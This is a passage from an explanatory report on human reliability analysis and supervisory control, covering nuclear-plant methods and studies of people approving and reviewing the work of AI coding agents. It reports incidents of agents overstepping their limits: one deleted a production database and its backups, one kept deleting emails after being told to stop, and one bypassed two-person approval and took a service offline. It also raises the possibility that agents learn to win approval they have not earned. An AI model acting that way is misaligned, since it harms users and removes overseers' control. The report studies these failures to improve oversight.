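The console example falls between moderate and high dependence. At high dependence, the second person, however careful they normally are, catches fewer than half of the faults the first one missed.

IDHEAS-ECA accounts for the chance to correct an error partly through a recovery factor, which divides the error's probability. An analyst may use it only if the crew can still correct the mistake, has a cue that reveals it, has someone responsible for watching for that cue, and has enough time left. The manual suggests no values for the factor because NRC staff had not studied recovery thoroughly enough to justify any. It also warns that the base probabilities come from people who already checked their own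 or each other's work, so an analyst who gives extra credit for routine checking may count it twice.

### Predictions tested against real crews

The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions from human reliability analysis with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator run by the Halden Reactor Project. Each crew faced an easier and a harder version of two accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods to predict how likely crews were to fail at particular tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand, and the experimenters analysed their performance without seeing the predictions.

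In one accident scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was damaged and isolate it. All 14 crews met the criterion for success in the easier version. In the harder version, radiation readings that would have helped them had failed, and seven crews did not meet it.

In the other accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. The harder version included faulty readings of the water levels. The crews watched the trends on their displays, but they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the supply and did not stop to work out the real levels. Some analysts would have had trouble predicting this failure of understanding because they treated diagnosis as a single step that comes before a crew chooses a procedure.

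According to the NRC's summary of the results, different methods gave widely different probabilities for the same task, whether it was easy or hard. Some predictions for the hardest tasks were far too optimistic because the analysts had either neglected diagnosis or identified the right problems but failed to account for them in the probability. Many analyses ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, and some assigned probabilities within a factor of ten of each other to very different tasks.

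*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the spread between calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", which presumably means a factor approaching 1,000.

No method consistently overestimated the probability of failure either. Regulators often assume that a particular method gives high estimates, and therefore that a plant that passes with it must be safe. The study does not support using any of the methods this way.

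Testing 14 crews can expose some bad predictions but not others. If seven of the 14 fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 77 per cent, so a prediction of 1 per cent would clearly be wrong. If none fail, the true rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, so the study could not show whether the right figure for an easy task was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that one failure makes the next more likely. In the accident with the lost water supply, crews were supposed to start a form of emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry. Every crew that missed this deadline still started the cooling before the core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had used dependence formulas based on THERP, and their predictions were too pessimistic.

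Between the two chances, the crews got new information from the condition of the plant. A second checker who sees only what the first one saw doesn't have that advantage. The NRC concluded that analysts should pay more attention to new information and changing conditions, and rely less on whether the crew, procedure or location is the same. This is a reason to give a second checker a different source of evidence.

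The international study could not separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it, because that requires several teams to use the same method. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reported a follow-up with crews on an American plant's simulator, in which more than one team of analysts applied each method. Researchers could therefore see where analysts with the same instructions diverged.

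According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the benchmark studies showed that much of the disagreement between analysts arises when they describe how the task could go wrong, before they calculate any probability. An analyst who doesn't consider that a crew might become absorbed in a procedure will leave that failure out of the estimate, however good the multipliers are. The NRC cites poor guidance on this stage as one of its main reasons for developing the IDHEAS family of methods. IDHEAS-ECA gives more detailed guidance, but its predictions have not yet been shown to be more accurate, because both benchmark studies predate it.

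### Where the multipliers come from

A probability such as 0.144 may be based largely on judgement rather than measurement. The SPAR-H manual does not clearly explain where its multipliers came from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* traces most of them to THERP, an older method, so SPAR-H's numbers do not independently confirm THERP's.

IDHEAS-ECA discloses more about its sources. NRC staff combined error data available by July 2019, relying most on systematic records from nuclear plants and least on laboratory experiments with students. They filled the gaps by interpolation and judgement. Where research suggested that a condition was harmful but gave no error rates, they used a placeholder weight of 1.1 or 1.2.

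These placeholders matter a great deal for supervisory control. A staff shortage has a weight of 1.1 at every step, so correcting it would appear to reduce errors by only about 9 per cent. An analyst could use this figure to argue against a second controller in a busy tower, although it is small because data are missing, not because the effect is known to be small. A more careful analyst would also account for the extra tasks the shortage leaves for one person, using the multitasking weights, which go as high as 30.

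The tables are also inconsistent about peer checks. The lack of a peer check has a weight of 1.1 if the analyst classifies it as a staffing problem. If it is classified as a problem with work practices, the weight is 10 for noticing and for acting, but still 1.1 for understanding and deciding. Two analysts assessing the same lone supervisor could therefore get estimates for noticing that differ ninefold.

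Defenders of the method can reply that the NRC has published its weights and identified the placeholder values, so other researchers can replace them. The NRC also collects results from operators' simulator training in a database called SACADA, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has a similar programme, and the Halden project continues to run experiments. The NRC wants to start each value from existing data or expert judgement and update it with Bayesian statistics as results arrive. It already does this for equipment failures.

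Simulator data should help most with tasks that crews practise often. Data on rare and confusing faults will accumulate more slowly. Operators in a training session also expect something to go wrong, so an experienced crew's error rate in a simulator may be lower than its error rate at the end of a quiet night shift.

### Overlapping conditions

A complex fault is often stressful because it is complex, so an analyst who applies one multiplier for complexity and another for stress counts some of the same difficulty twice. In a 2009 dissertation, Groth found that conditions overlap in almost every set that analysts use, but that few methods account for the overlap. She proposed a causal model in which complexity could raise stress, which could in turn raise the chance of error. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*,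 examined the same problem in SPAR-H.

The size of the error depends on how much the conditions overlap. In the SPAR-H example, suppose the complexity and poor displays caused all the stress, and their multipliers already included its effect. Dropping the separate multiplier for stress would then lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.34, using the odds correction in both cases. If the operator was also under stress for an unrelated reason, dropping that multiplier would make the estimate too low.

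IDHEAS-ECA deals with overlap between conditions mainly by instructing analysts to assess familiarity, information and complexity first, and then leave out any other condition that describes the same difficulty. For example, if a procedure makes operators choose between several strategies, the analyst should count this as complexity and not also as a procedure that requires judgement. The advice is sensible, but it relies on analysts recognising the overlap, and in the benchmark studies analysts often described the same situation differently. A causal model would make the assumed overlap explicit, although someone would still have to find the data to estimate it.

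### Using the methods outside a conventional control room

The error probabilities in IDHEAS-ECA fit a conventional nuclear control room best. The lowest values, 1 in 10,000 for noticing or acting and 1 in 1,000 for understanding or deciding, assume a crew with supervision and peer checking. A remote operator working alone from home would have neither, so using these values unchanged would overstate that person's reliability.

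Some of the tables cover automation. Unclear division of work between people and automation has a weight of 9 for carrying out an action, and a system whose failure modes are not apparent to its operators has a weight of 2 for understanding. But these weights cannot represent everything that happens when a person supervises an unfamiliar machine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that new applications, such as cybersecurity, may need a more detailed description of human tasks than the method provides. It designed the broader IDHEAS framework so that others could adapt it, and researchers have proposed new definitions and multipliers for using SPAR-H in the petroleum industry.

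An adapted method still needs error data from the new kind of work. For rare emergencies, the data may have to come from simulators and expert judgement, as in nuclear power. Where work involves many similar decisions, such as reviewing the actions of AI agents, an organisation can measure errors more directly by planting known faults and counting how many its reviewers catch. With 300 planted faults and a true detection rate of 80 per cent, the measured rate would usually fall within about five percentage points of the true rate. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones and arrive during ordinary work, including its busiest hours. Otherwise the measured rate would overstate how well reviewers detect real faults, however many faults were planted.

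## People approving and reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and can run commands, edit files or use websites. The person who set the task supervises it. Most research on this supervision concerns programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily.

### What the supervisor has to do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that experienced developers oversee agents by setting limits beforehand, working out a plan with them, watching them run and reviewing the results afterwards. During the work, an agent may stop to ask for permission to run a command or open a file, which developers call a permission prompt.

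Agents write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for agents and about 5 for an adult reader. Many developers also run several agents at once, and three was the most common number among the 14 experienced users interviewed for the paper. Three agents writing continuously would produce text about 19 to 26 times as fast as their supervisor could read it.

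These developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, much as operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment left drones circling. Long and colleagues built a planning tool and dashboard to help, and 16 developers completed coding tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate with it. But they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them, so higher output per supervisor is weak evidence that people intervene more reliably.

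*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Eighty-three per cent said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they had not written, tracking changes across files and agents, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

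Someone supervising an AI agent, like an operator in a control room, sees mostly normal activity, and the failures that matter are rare. But an agent that asks for permission waits for the answer, so the pressure to answer quickly comes mostly from the supervisor's wish to get the work done. A Patriot missile system in automatic mode, by contrast, fires unless someone objects. Plant operators have years to learn the faults of one plant, while each new task for an agent can bring unfamiliar mistakes. Operators also have instruments that measure the plant directly, but an agent's supervisor often relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

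### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how well people catch a dangerous request among safe ones. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

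Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated classifier, a separate AI model that checks actions before they run, and it blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers follow from the totals:

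| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too. Together, testers and classifier would have stopped 89.6 per cent, hardly more than the classifier alone. The failures of two operators at one console tend to coincide in the same way. A person who had to judge only a few doubtful commands might add more, but the study did not test that.

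### Why the testers may have missed it

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison, since it published the results while announcing that the classifier would replace most permission prompts by default. The choice of commands could also have affected the result. The classifier missed 11 per cent of the commands in the tester study, but Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where an agent went further than its user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

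The setting was also artificial. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, and had little to lose if something went wrong. Some may have correctly assumed that a destructive command could do no real damage there. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue, in which people who are asked for permission many times stop examining what they approve. Tiredness is one possible cause. Clicking "approve" may also have become a habit, or the testers may have reasonably concluded after 50 safe prompts that the next would be safe, much as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. It may also be that the testers who had answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The published figures are not enough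 to tell these explanations apart, but a break would help a tired tester much more than one who had stopped expecting danger.

People did far better in an experiment with non-programmers, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 34 participants approved or denied each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6 per cent of these and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required.

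More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unwanted, the session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. Any of these differences could explain why they did better than Anthropic's testers, so 13.6 per cent is not a fixed limit on human attention. But participants still approved unwanted actions that looked harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do.

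Fewer prompts did not make people stricter either. Yan had another group set rules in advance for four types of action, and they mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time. This group saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the first group, but approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the rules people chose determined which prompts they saw. Still, the difference in approval rates is hard to explain by the number of prompts alone.

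### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively. The approval rate alone does not show whether people check carefully or barely look. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99.9 per cent.

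The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This suggests that they still use some judgement, but the two rates measure different things. Users often reject a plan just to revise it, and they may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they want. Plans are also easier to judge than permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most permission prompts show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a view of the changes to a file.

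Careful checking also takes a lot of time for each problem it finds. A developer who gets 200 prompts a day and needs 30 seconds to check each one properly would spend 100 minutes a day checking. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that is more than eight hours of checking for each dangerous command. Unsurprisingly, many people switch the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

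*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For instance, a prompt to run a script may show the script's name but not its contents. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a prompt prevented damage.

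Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users had chosen which mode to work in. If they tended to choose manual approval for riskier work, that could explain some or all of the difference.

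In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing the finished code does not make up for this lack of scrutiny, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

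Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than those who had not to approve actions without close review (70 per cent against 43 per cent). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of seven types of action. The survey relied on developers' reports of their own habits and cannot establish what caused them.

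Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners checked an agent depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. An agent that learns from past approvals could therefore infer preferences its user doesn't have.

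### Defects that pass the tests

Supervisors also have to judge the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

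Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would not either. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got towards finding and fixing each silent defect:

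| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Got a result that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed the other two defects through more general checking or by reading the code. The largest loss came when participants checked something but not the right thing. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining cases succeeded at each later step, but those steps together still lost a third of the cases that reached them.

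Heavy taskload is unlikely to be the main reason, because participants had only one agent and a short program, and decided for themselves when to move on. But they had to relate the requirements to code they had not written and think of a case in which it would fail, which involves many interacting elements. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, as one would expect if schemas help, although these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

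Some participants took a passing check to mean the code was correct, much as the operators at Three Mile Island trusted the lamp. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some experienced developers also treated test results as a guarantee of correct code.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects in the second round, up from 28 per cent in the first. Their checks seemed better targeted, though no more frequent. A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The latter figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative.

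The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. More serious failures may be among the harder to catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated the more severe kinds of agent failure as harder to notice. But they were judging described scenarios, and some failures may seem severe because people expect to miss them.

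### Too little time to stop an agent

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of those, the system was highly autonomous, meaning it took the lead while the person only delegated, approved or observed.

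About a third of the incidents involved high autonomy. People therefore lacked time to intervene in 22 per cent of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1 per cent of the rest. These figures come from public reports, and Wang and colleagues caution against treating them as rates in everyday use. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so the comparison is partly between newer and older systems.

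In one of these incidents, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A supervisor watching the screen would probably have been too late to stop it. To prevent the deletion, someone had to block the command before it ran or deny the agent permission to delete the database.

In another 42 incidents, someone tried to intervene and could not regain control. One user saw an agent deleting her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She had noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do, but the fourth step failed because the stop command did not work.

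An approval step does not guarantee a chance to intervene. According to Wang and colleagues, the step may be missing for the one action that matters, the agent may bypass it, or the person may come to approve everything. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and so avoided the two-person approval normally required for production changes. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

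When mistakes develop more slowly, a supervisor can still intervene if they check at the right time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. The 48 participants finished 13.5 per cent faster with checks during the task because they had less work to redo after an error, and 81 per cent preferred these checks. The result supports earlier checks, but the experiment did not test whether people would stop an irreversible action in time.

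### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it does. Their position paper extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents, and some steps in the argument have much better support than others:

| Step in the argument | Main support |
|---|---|
| Oversight requires attention, awareness of what the agent is doing and the skill to judge it. | Decades of research on automation |
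| Current agents make this difficult by producing too much to read and asking for too many approvals. | Interviews and users' reports, and now experiments such as Anthropic's |
| Long use of AI weakens the skills and critical thinking that oversight requires. | Studies of other automation and AI tools, some of them preliminary |
| Careless approvals then train future agents to win approval without deserving it. | Indirect evidence and reasoning |

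Mitchell and colleagues summarise the third step as "oversight degrades the overseer". But much of the evidence is about people who let a machine do the work, such as writing an essay. Someone who reviews an agent's code closely may be practising the skills needed for oversight. The participants in the silent-defect study improved between rounds, although one session cannot show what happens over years. They also found out quickly which solutions had failed, while a developer may not hear about a missed defect for months, if ever.

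The fourth step depends on companies training and evaluating their models partly on human feedback. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals would reward that style over careful work. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop. They cite research showing that users prefer models that agree with them, which makes the loop plausible but does not show that it has occurred.

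They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the work unfolds. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

The evidence on how users adapt with experience is mixed. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Experienced users may have become less vigilant, or they may have learned to stop checking every step and intervene only when something looks wrong. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group let through.

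## Reducing load, and depending less on timely human action

Some remedies reduce the load on the supervisor, while others make the outcome depend less on the supervisor acting in time. A clearer display reduces load and can help an operator who has 18 minutes to find a leak. When someone has nine seconds to stop an AI agent from deleting a database, only a design that prevents or reverses the deletion would work.

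| Remedy | What it mainly improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Displays that show how the process works | Understanding | Design work, retraining and extra sensors |
| Marking recent changes | Understanding after an absence | Clutter for people who were watching all along |
| Adaptive automation | Any step, by freeing capacity | Extra effort and confusion at each switch |
| Load-aware routing of alerts | Noticing the alerts that matter | Some real alerts stay hidden |
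| Relief, rotation and help | Noticing, and capacity in busy periods | Staff time and handovers |
| Safe defaults and reversible actions | Time available | Delays and unnecessary stops |
| Automatic checks | Fewer decisions for the person | Nobody looks at what the check misses |
| Fast halts | Acting | Useful only where stopping is safe |

### Displays that show how the process works

Conventional control-room displays show what each piece of equipment is doing, and the operator has to work out whether the readings are consistent with one another. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, puts the relations between readings on the screen. The designer analyses what the plant is for, which physical laws govern it and which equipment does the work. The display then shows whether the readings fit those laws, such as the conservation of mass.

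For the leaking tank, a designer could draw the inflow and the outflow as two bars, one above the other, and join their ends with a line. A vertical line means the flows match and the level should be steady. With the inflow and outflow both at half a cubic metre a minute, the operator would see a vertical line beside a falling level, and the mismatch would be easy to see without any arithmetic.

This mainly helps with understanding, especially for unfamiliar faults. Any leak upsets the balance, so the designer does not have to foresee its cause. Alarm rationalization, by contrast, works best for events that engineers have foreseen.

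In a study published in 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The displays improved situation awareness in scenarios that had no written procedure, mainly while operators were detecting the problem. They had no clear benefit in the other conditions, and operators using them occasionally did worse on a single measure. The displays therefore seem most useful as an addition to procedures.

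An ecological display also depends on its sensors. If the inflow meter reads too high, the screen will suggest a leak that does not exist. At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the coolant level in the core, so a new display alone could not have shown it. Ecological displays are harder to design for an AI agent's work, because software has no mass balance to plot. A programmer can sometimes find a similar rule, for example that a charge and an equal refund must add up to zero.

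### Finding out what has changed

A supervisor who returns from another task needs to know what happened in the meantime. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) tested a simple aid for this in a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls a vessel's thrusters to hold it in place.

Twenty-two students monitored nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position. In half of the 12 scenarios, they left the readings for about two minutes to do a different task. A loud alarm then signalled them to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel. In half of the scenarios, arrows marked the readings that had risen or fallen significantly.

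| | Correct without arrows | Correct with arrows |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 80% | 70% |
| After an interruption | 58% | 78% |

The arrows restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the interruption, but not the speed. After an interruption, correct responses took 23.9 seconds with the arrows and 26.4 without, compared with 14.6 for people who had neither an interruption nor arrows. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that someone who returns to a task has to remember what they were doing as well as find out what has changed, and the arrows help only with the changes. A short note of the person's last goal might help them remember, though the experiment did not test this.

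The fall from 80 to 70 per cent among people who had been watching throughout was not statistically significant, but with only 66 responses in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real decline. Participants complained that the arrows were distracting when they had not been away. They rated their workload only slightly higher with the arrows, averaging 53 rather than 50 on a scale of up to 150. It would make sense to show the arrows only when someone returns.

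The alarm signalled when to look, so the results concern participants' understanding and decisions, not their ability to notice a problem unaided. The arrows also marked only rises and falls, so they did not flag a frozen reading, which could be a sign of a fault.

### Automation that takes over when load rises

Adaptive automation takes over some of a person's tasks when load is high and hands them back when it falls. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes two triggers that earlier researchers used for this: signals from the body, such as brain activity or heart rate, and the number of mistakes the person makes. Mistakes are easy to count in some jobs, but a system triggered by them responds only after performance has suffered.

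Body signals could give an earlier warning. In the laboratory, combinations of them have identified load with over 90 per cent accuracy, but people had to wear sensors and use eye trackers. Even 90 per cent may not be enough, because overload may be rare. If an operator is overloaded 5 per cent of the time, and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of both overloaded and normal moments, about two-thirds of its overload warnings will be false.

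Some evidence suggests that help works better when it is well timed. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell reported an experiment in which a computer helped operators of simulated unmanned aircraft when their body signals indicated high load. This improved performance more than help at random times, and it worked better when the researchers set the trigger for each person separately.

Switching itself has a drawback. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) investigated it in three studies of 40 people each, but the automation switched on and off during a run only in the last study. Participants, nearly all military personnel, used a joystick for a tracking task while they also monitored gauges, answered radio calls and managed pumps. The tracking changed between manual and automatic every five minutes in a 20-minute run.

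The automation reduced participants' average workload rating from 51 to 37 per cent and raised their overall performance score slightly, from 94.1 to 95.2. But their pupils were larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before it, which Rowan interprets as a temporary rise in workload. The difference was not significant when he compared the minute before a switch with the minute after. He found no drop in performance around the switches.

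The pupil result may not be due to the automation alone, because at least one switch in every run coincided with a change in how busy the other tasks were. More worryingly, 15 of the 40 participants did not immediately notice that automatic tracking was on, despite six cues and extra training. Someone who keeps steering after the computer has taken over gains nothing from the automation. The opposite mistake, assuming that the computer is still steering after it has handed the task back, would leave nobody in control.

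Rowan's switches followed a timer, so the study measured the extra effort of switching but did not test whether load is a good trigger. A load-based system would switch when the person was already very busy, when the extra effort might do more harm. Frequent switching would also cancel much of the benefit. If each switch requires 30 seconds of extra effort, switching every five minutes takes up 10 per cent of the time, and switching every minute takes up half. Designers can reduce the number of switches by handing a task back only when load has fallen well below the level that triggered the help.

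### Showing fewer alerts to a busy person

Conklin and colleagues propose using load to decide which AI-generated alerts a person sees. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who operates the combat control system and also monitors a network of nearly 1,000 nodes for cyberattacks. An AI system investigates suspicious events and explains its reasoning, but produces explanations faster than anyone can read them. A 2023 industry report they cite found a similar problem on land, where security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them.

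A common solution is to show people the cases that look riskiest or about which the AI is least certain. The submarine proposal would also take account of how busy the sailor is. It infers this from the state of the vessel, so nobody has to wear a sensor:

| State of the submarine | Estimated load |
|---|---|
| Torpedo in the water, or someone overboard | High |
| At periscope depth, or travelling on the surface | High |
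| Tracking more than 15 contacts, such as nearby ships | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |
| Deep | Low |

When the sailor's load is high, the AI handles more of the low-value alerts itself. The system also uses a separate estimate of exposure to attack, and shows the sailor more alerts while communication links are open because an attacker could get in through them. During a torpedo attack with no links open, load is high and exposure is low, so fewer alerts reach the sailor.

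Nobody has tested this system. Conklin and colleagues describe their main claim, that the vessel's state predicts how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis, and they say the rules need calibration. The rules also estimate taskload rather than mental workload, so a trainee and a veteran would get the same result.

Whether hiding alerts helps depends on how many the person could have examined. Suppose 200 alerts arrive in an hour, one of them is a real attack, and the sailor would recognise it on reading it. A busy sailor who has time for 20 alerts and picks them at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the attack. If the AI shows only the 20 it rates riskiest, and the attack is among them 80 per cent of the time, the sailor's chance rises to 80 per cent. But a sailor with time to read all 200 would have found the attack anyway, so hiding 180 would lower the chance from 100 to 80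 per cent. A system that wrongly judged the sailor to be busy could therefore make detection less likely.

The proposal's two safeguards are a log of every alert the AI handles alone and periodic reviews that the sailor cannot skip. The log would help people find a missed attack later, perhaps too late to stop it. The reviews might keep the sailor in practice and reveal whether the AI is hiding the wrong alerts, but they add work. If they were held only in quiet periods, they would not show how well the sailor reviews alerts under load.

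An attacker might also manipulate the load estimate. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals for this reason, but they still list the volume of alerts as an input to the sailor's estimated capacity. If an intruder could set off many harmless alerts, the system might classify the sailor as overloaded and hide more of the alerts it rated as unimportant, possibly including the one that mattered.

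### Relief, rotation and the authority to get help

Supervisors also need a job that people can do well for hours at a time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, cites four conditions for effective oversight. The person must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to work and intend to do the job properly. A better display mainly helps with knowledge and does little for someone who is exhausted or has stopped caring.

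Faas and colleagues held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI was weak and checking there, or concentrating on borderline cases. These findings reflect participants' impressions rather than measured error rates. A supervisor who checks selectively would also need to sample some of the other answers at random, or errors in unexpected places would go unnoticed.

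Rotating supervisors is meant to counter the loss of attention that Bainbridge thought would set in after about half an hour of monitoring. But each new supervisor has to learn the current state of the process. If this takes 15 minutes alongside the person who is leaving, half-hour turns require 50 per cent more staff time, and two-hour turns require 12.5 per cent more. Frequent rotation therefore suits remote agents who answer separate requests better than it suits operators of a chemical plant. Arrows that mark recent changes might also make handovers safer, though van der Kleij and colleagues did not test this.

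A supervisor also needs the authority to call for help and a clear rule about when to use it. At Washington, a rule based on the number of aircraft would not have relied on the controller's own estimate of how busy he was. The risk-assessment tool the NTSB recommended would also reduce this reliance.

Help must arrive before the busiest moment, because the supervisor has to brief the helper. If a briefing takes five minutes and the load can double in three, the supervisor has to ask for help before they feel overloaded. Letting the supervisor refuse new work can be quicker, because nobody needs a briefing. Zoox, for example, has a policy of making fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are busy.

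### Designs that buy time or do without it

A machine's default response when nobody answers can matter as much as how well the supervisor decides. Suppose an automated system proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the supervisor answers 80 per cent of the requests in time. Among the requests answered in time, the supervisor approves all the safe actions and rejects 90 per cent of the dangerous ones.

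| If nobody answers in time | Dangerous actions that go ahead | Safe actions held up |
|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | 2.8 | 0 |
| The action waits | 0.8 | 198 |

Waiting is much safer here, but it delays about a fifth of the useful work and depends on the supervisor staying careful. If constant requests for approval reduced the share of dangerous actions that the supervisor rejects from 90 to 65 per cent, 2.8 of the ten dangerous actions would again go ahead, and the safety advantage would disappear. At the 13.6 per cent rejection rate of Anthropic's testers, 6.9 would go ahead.

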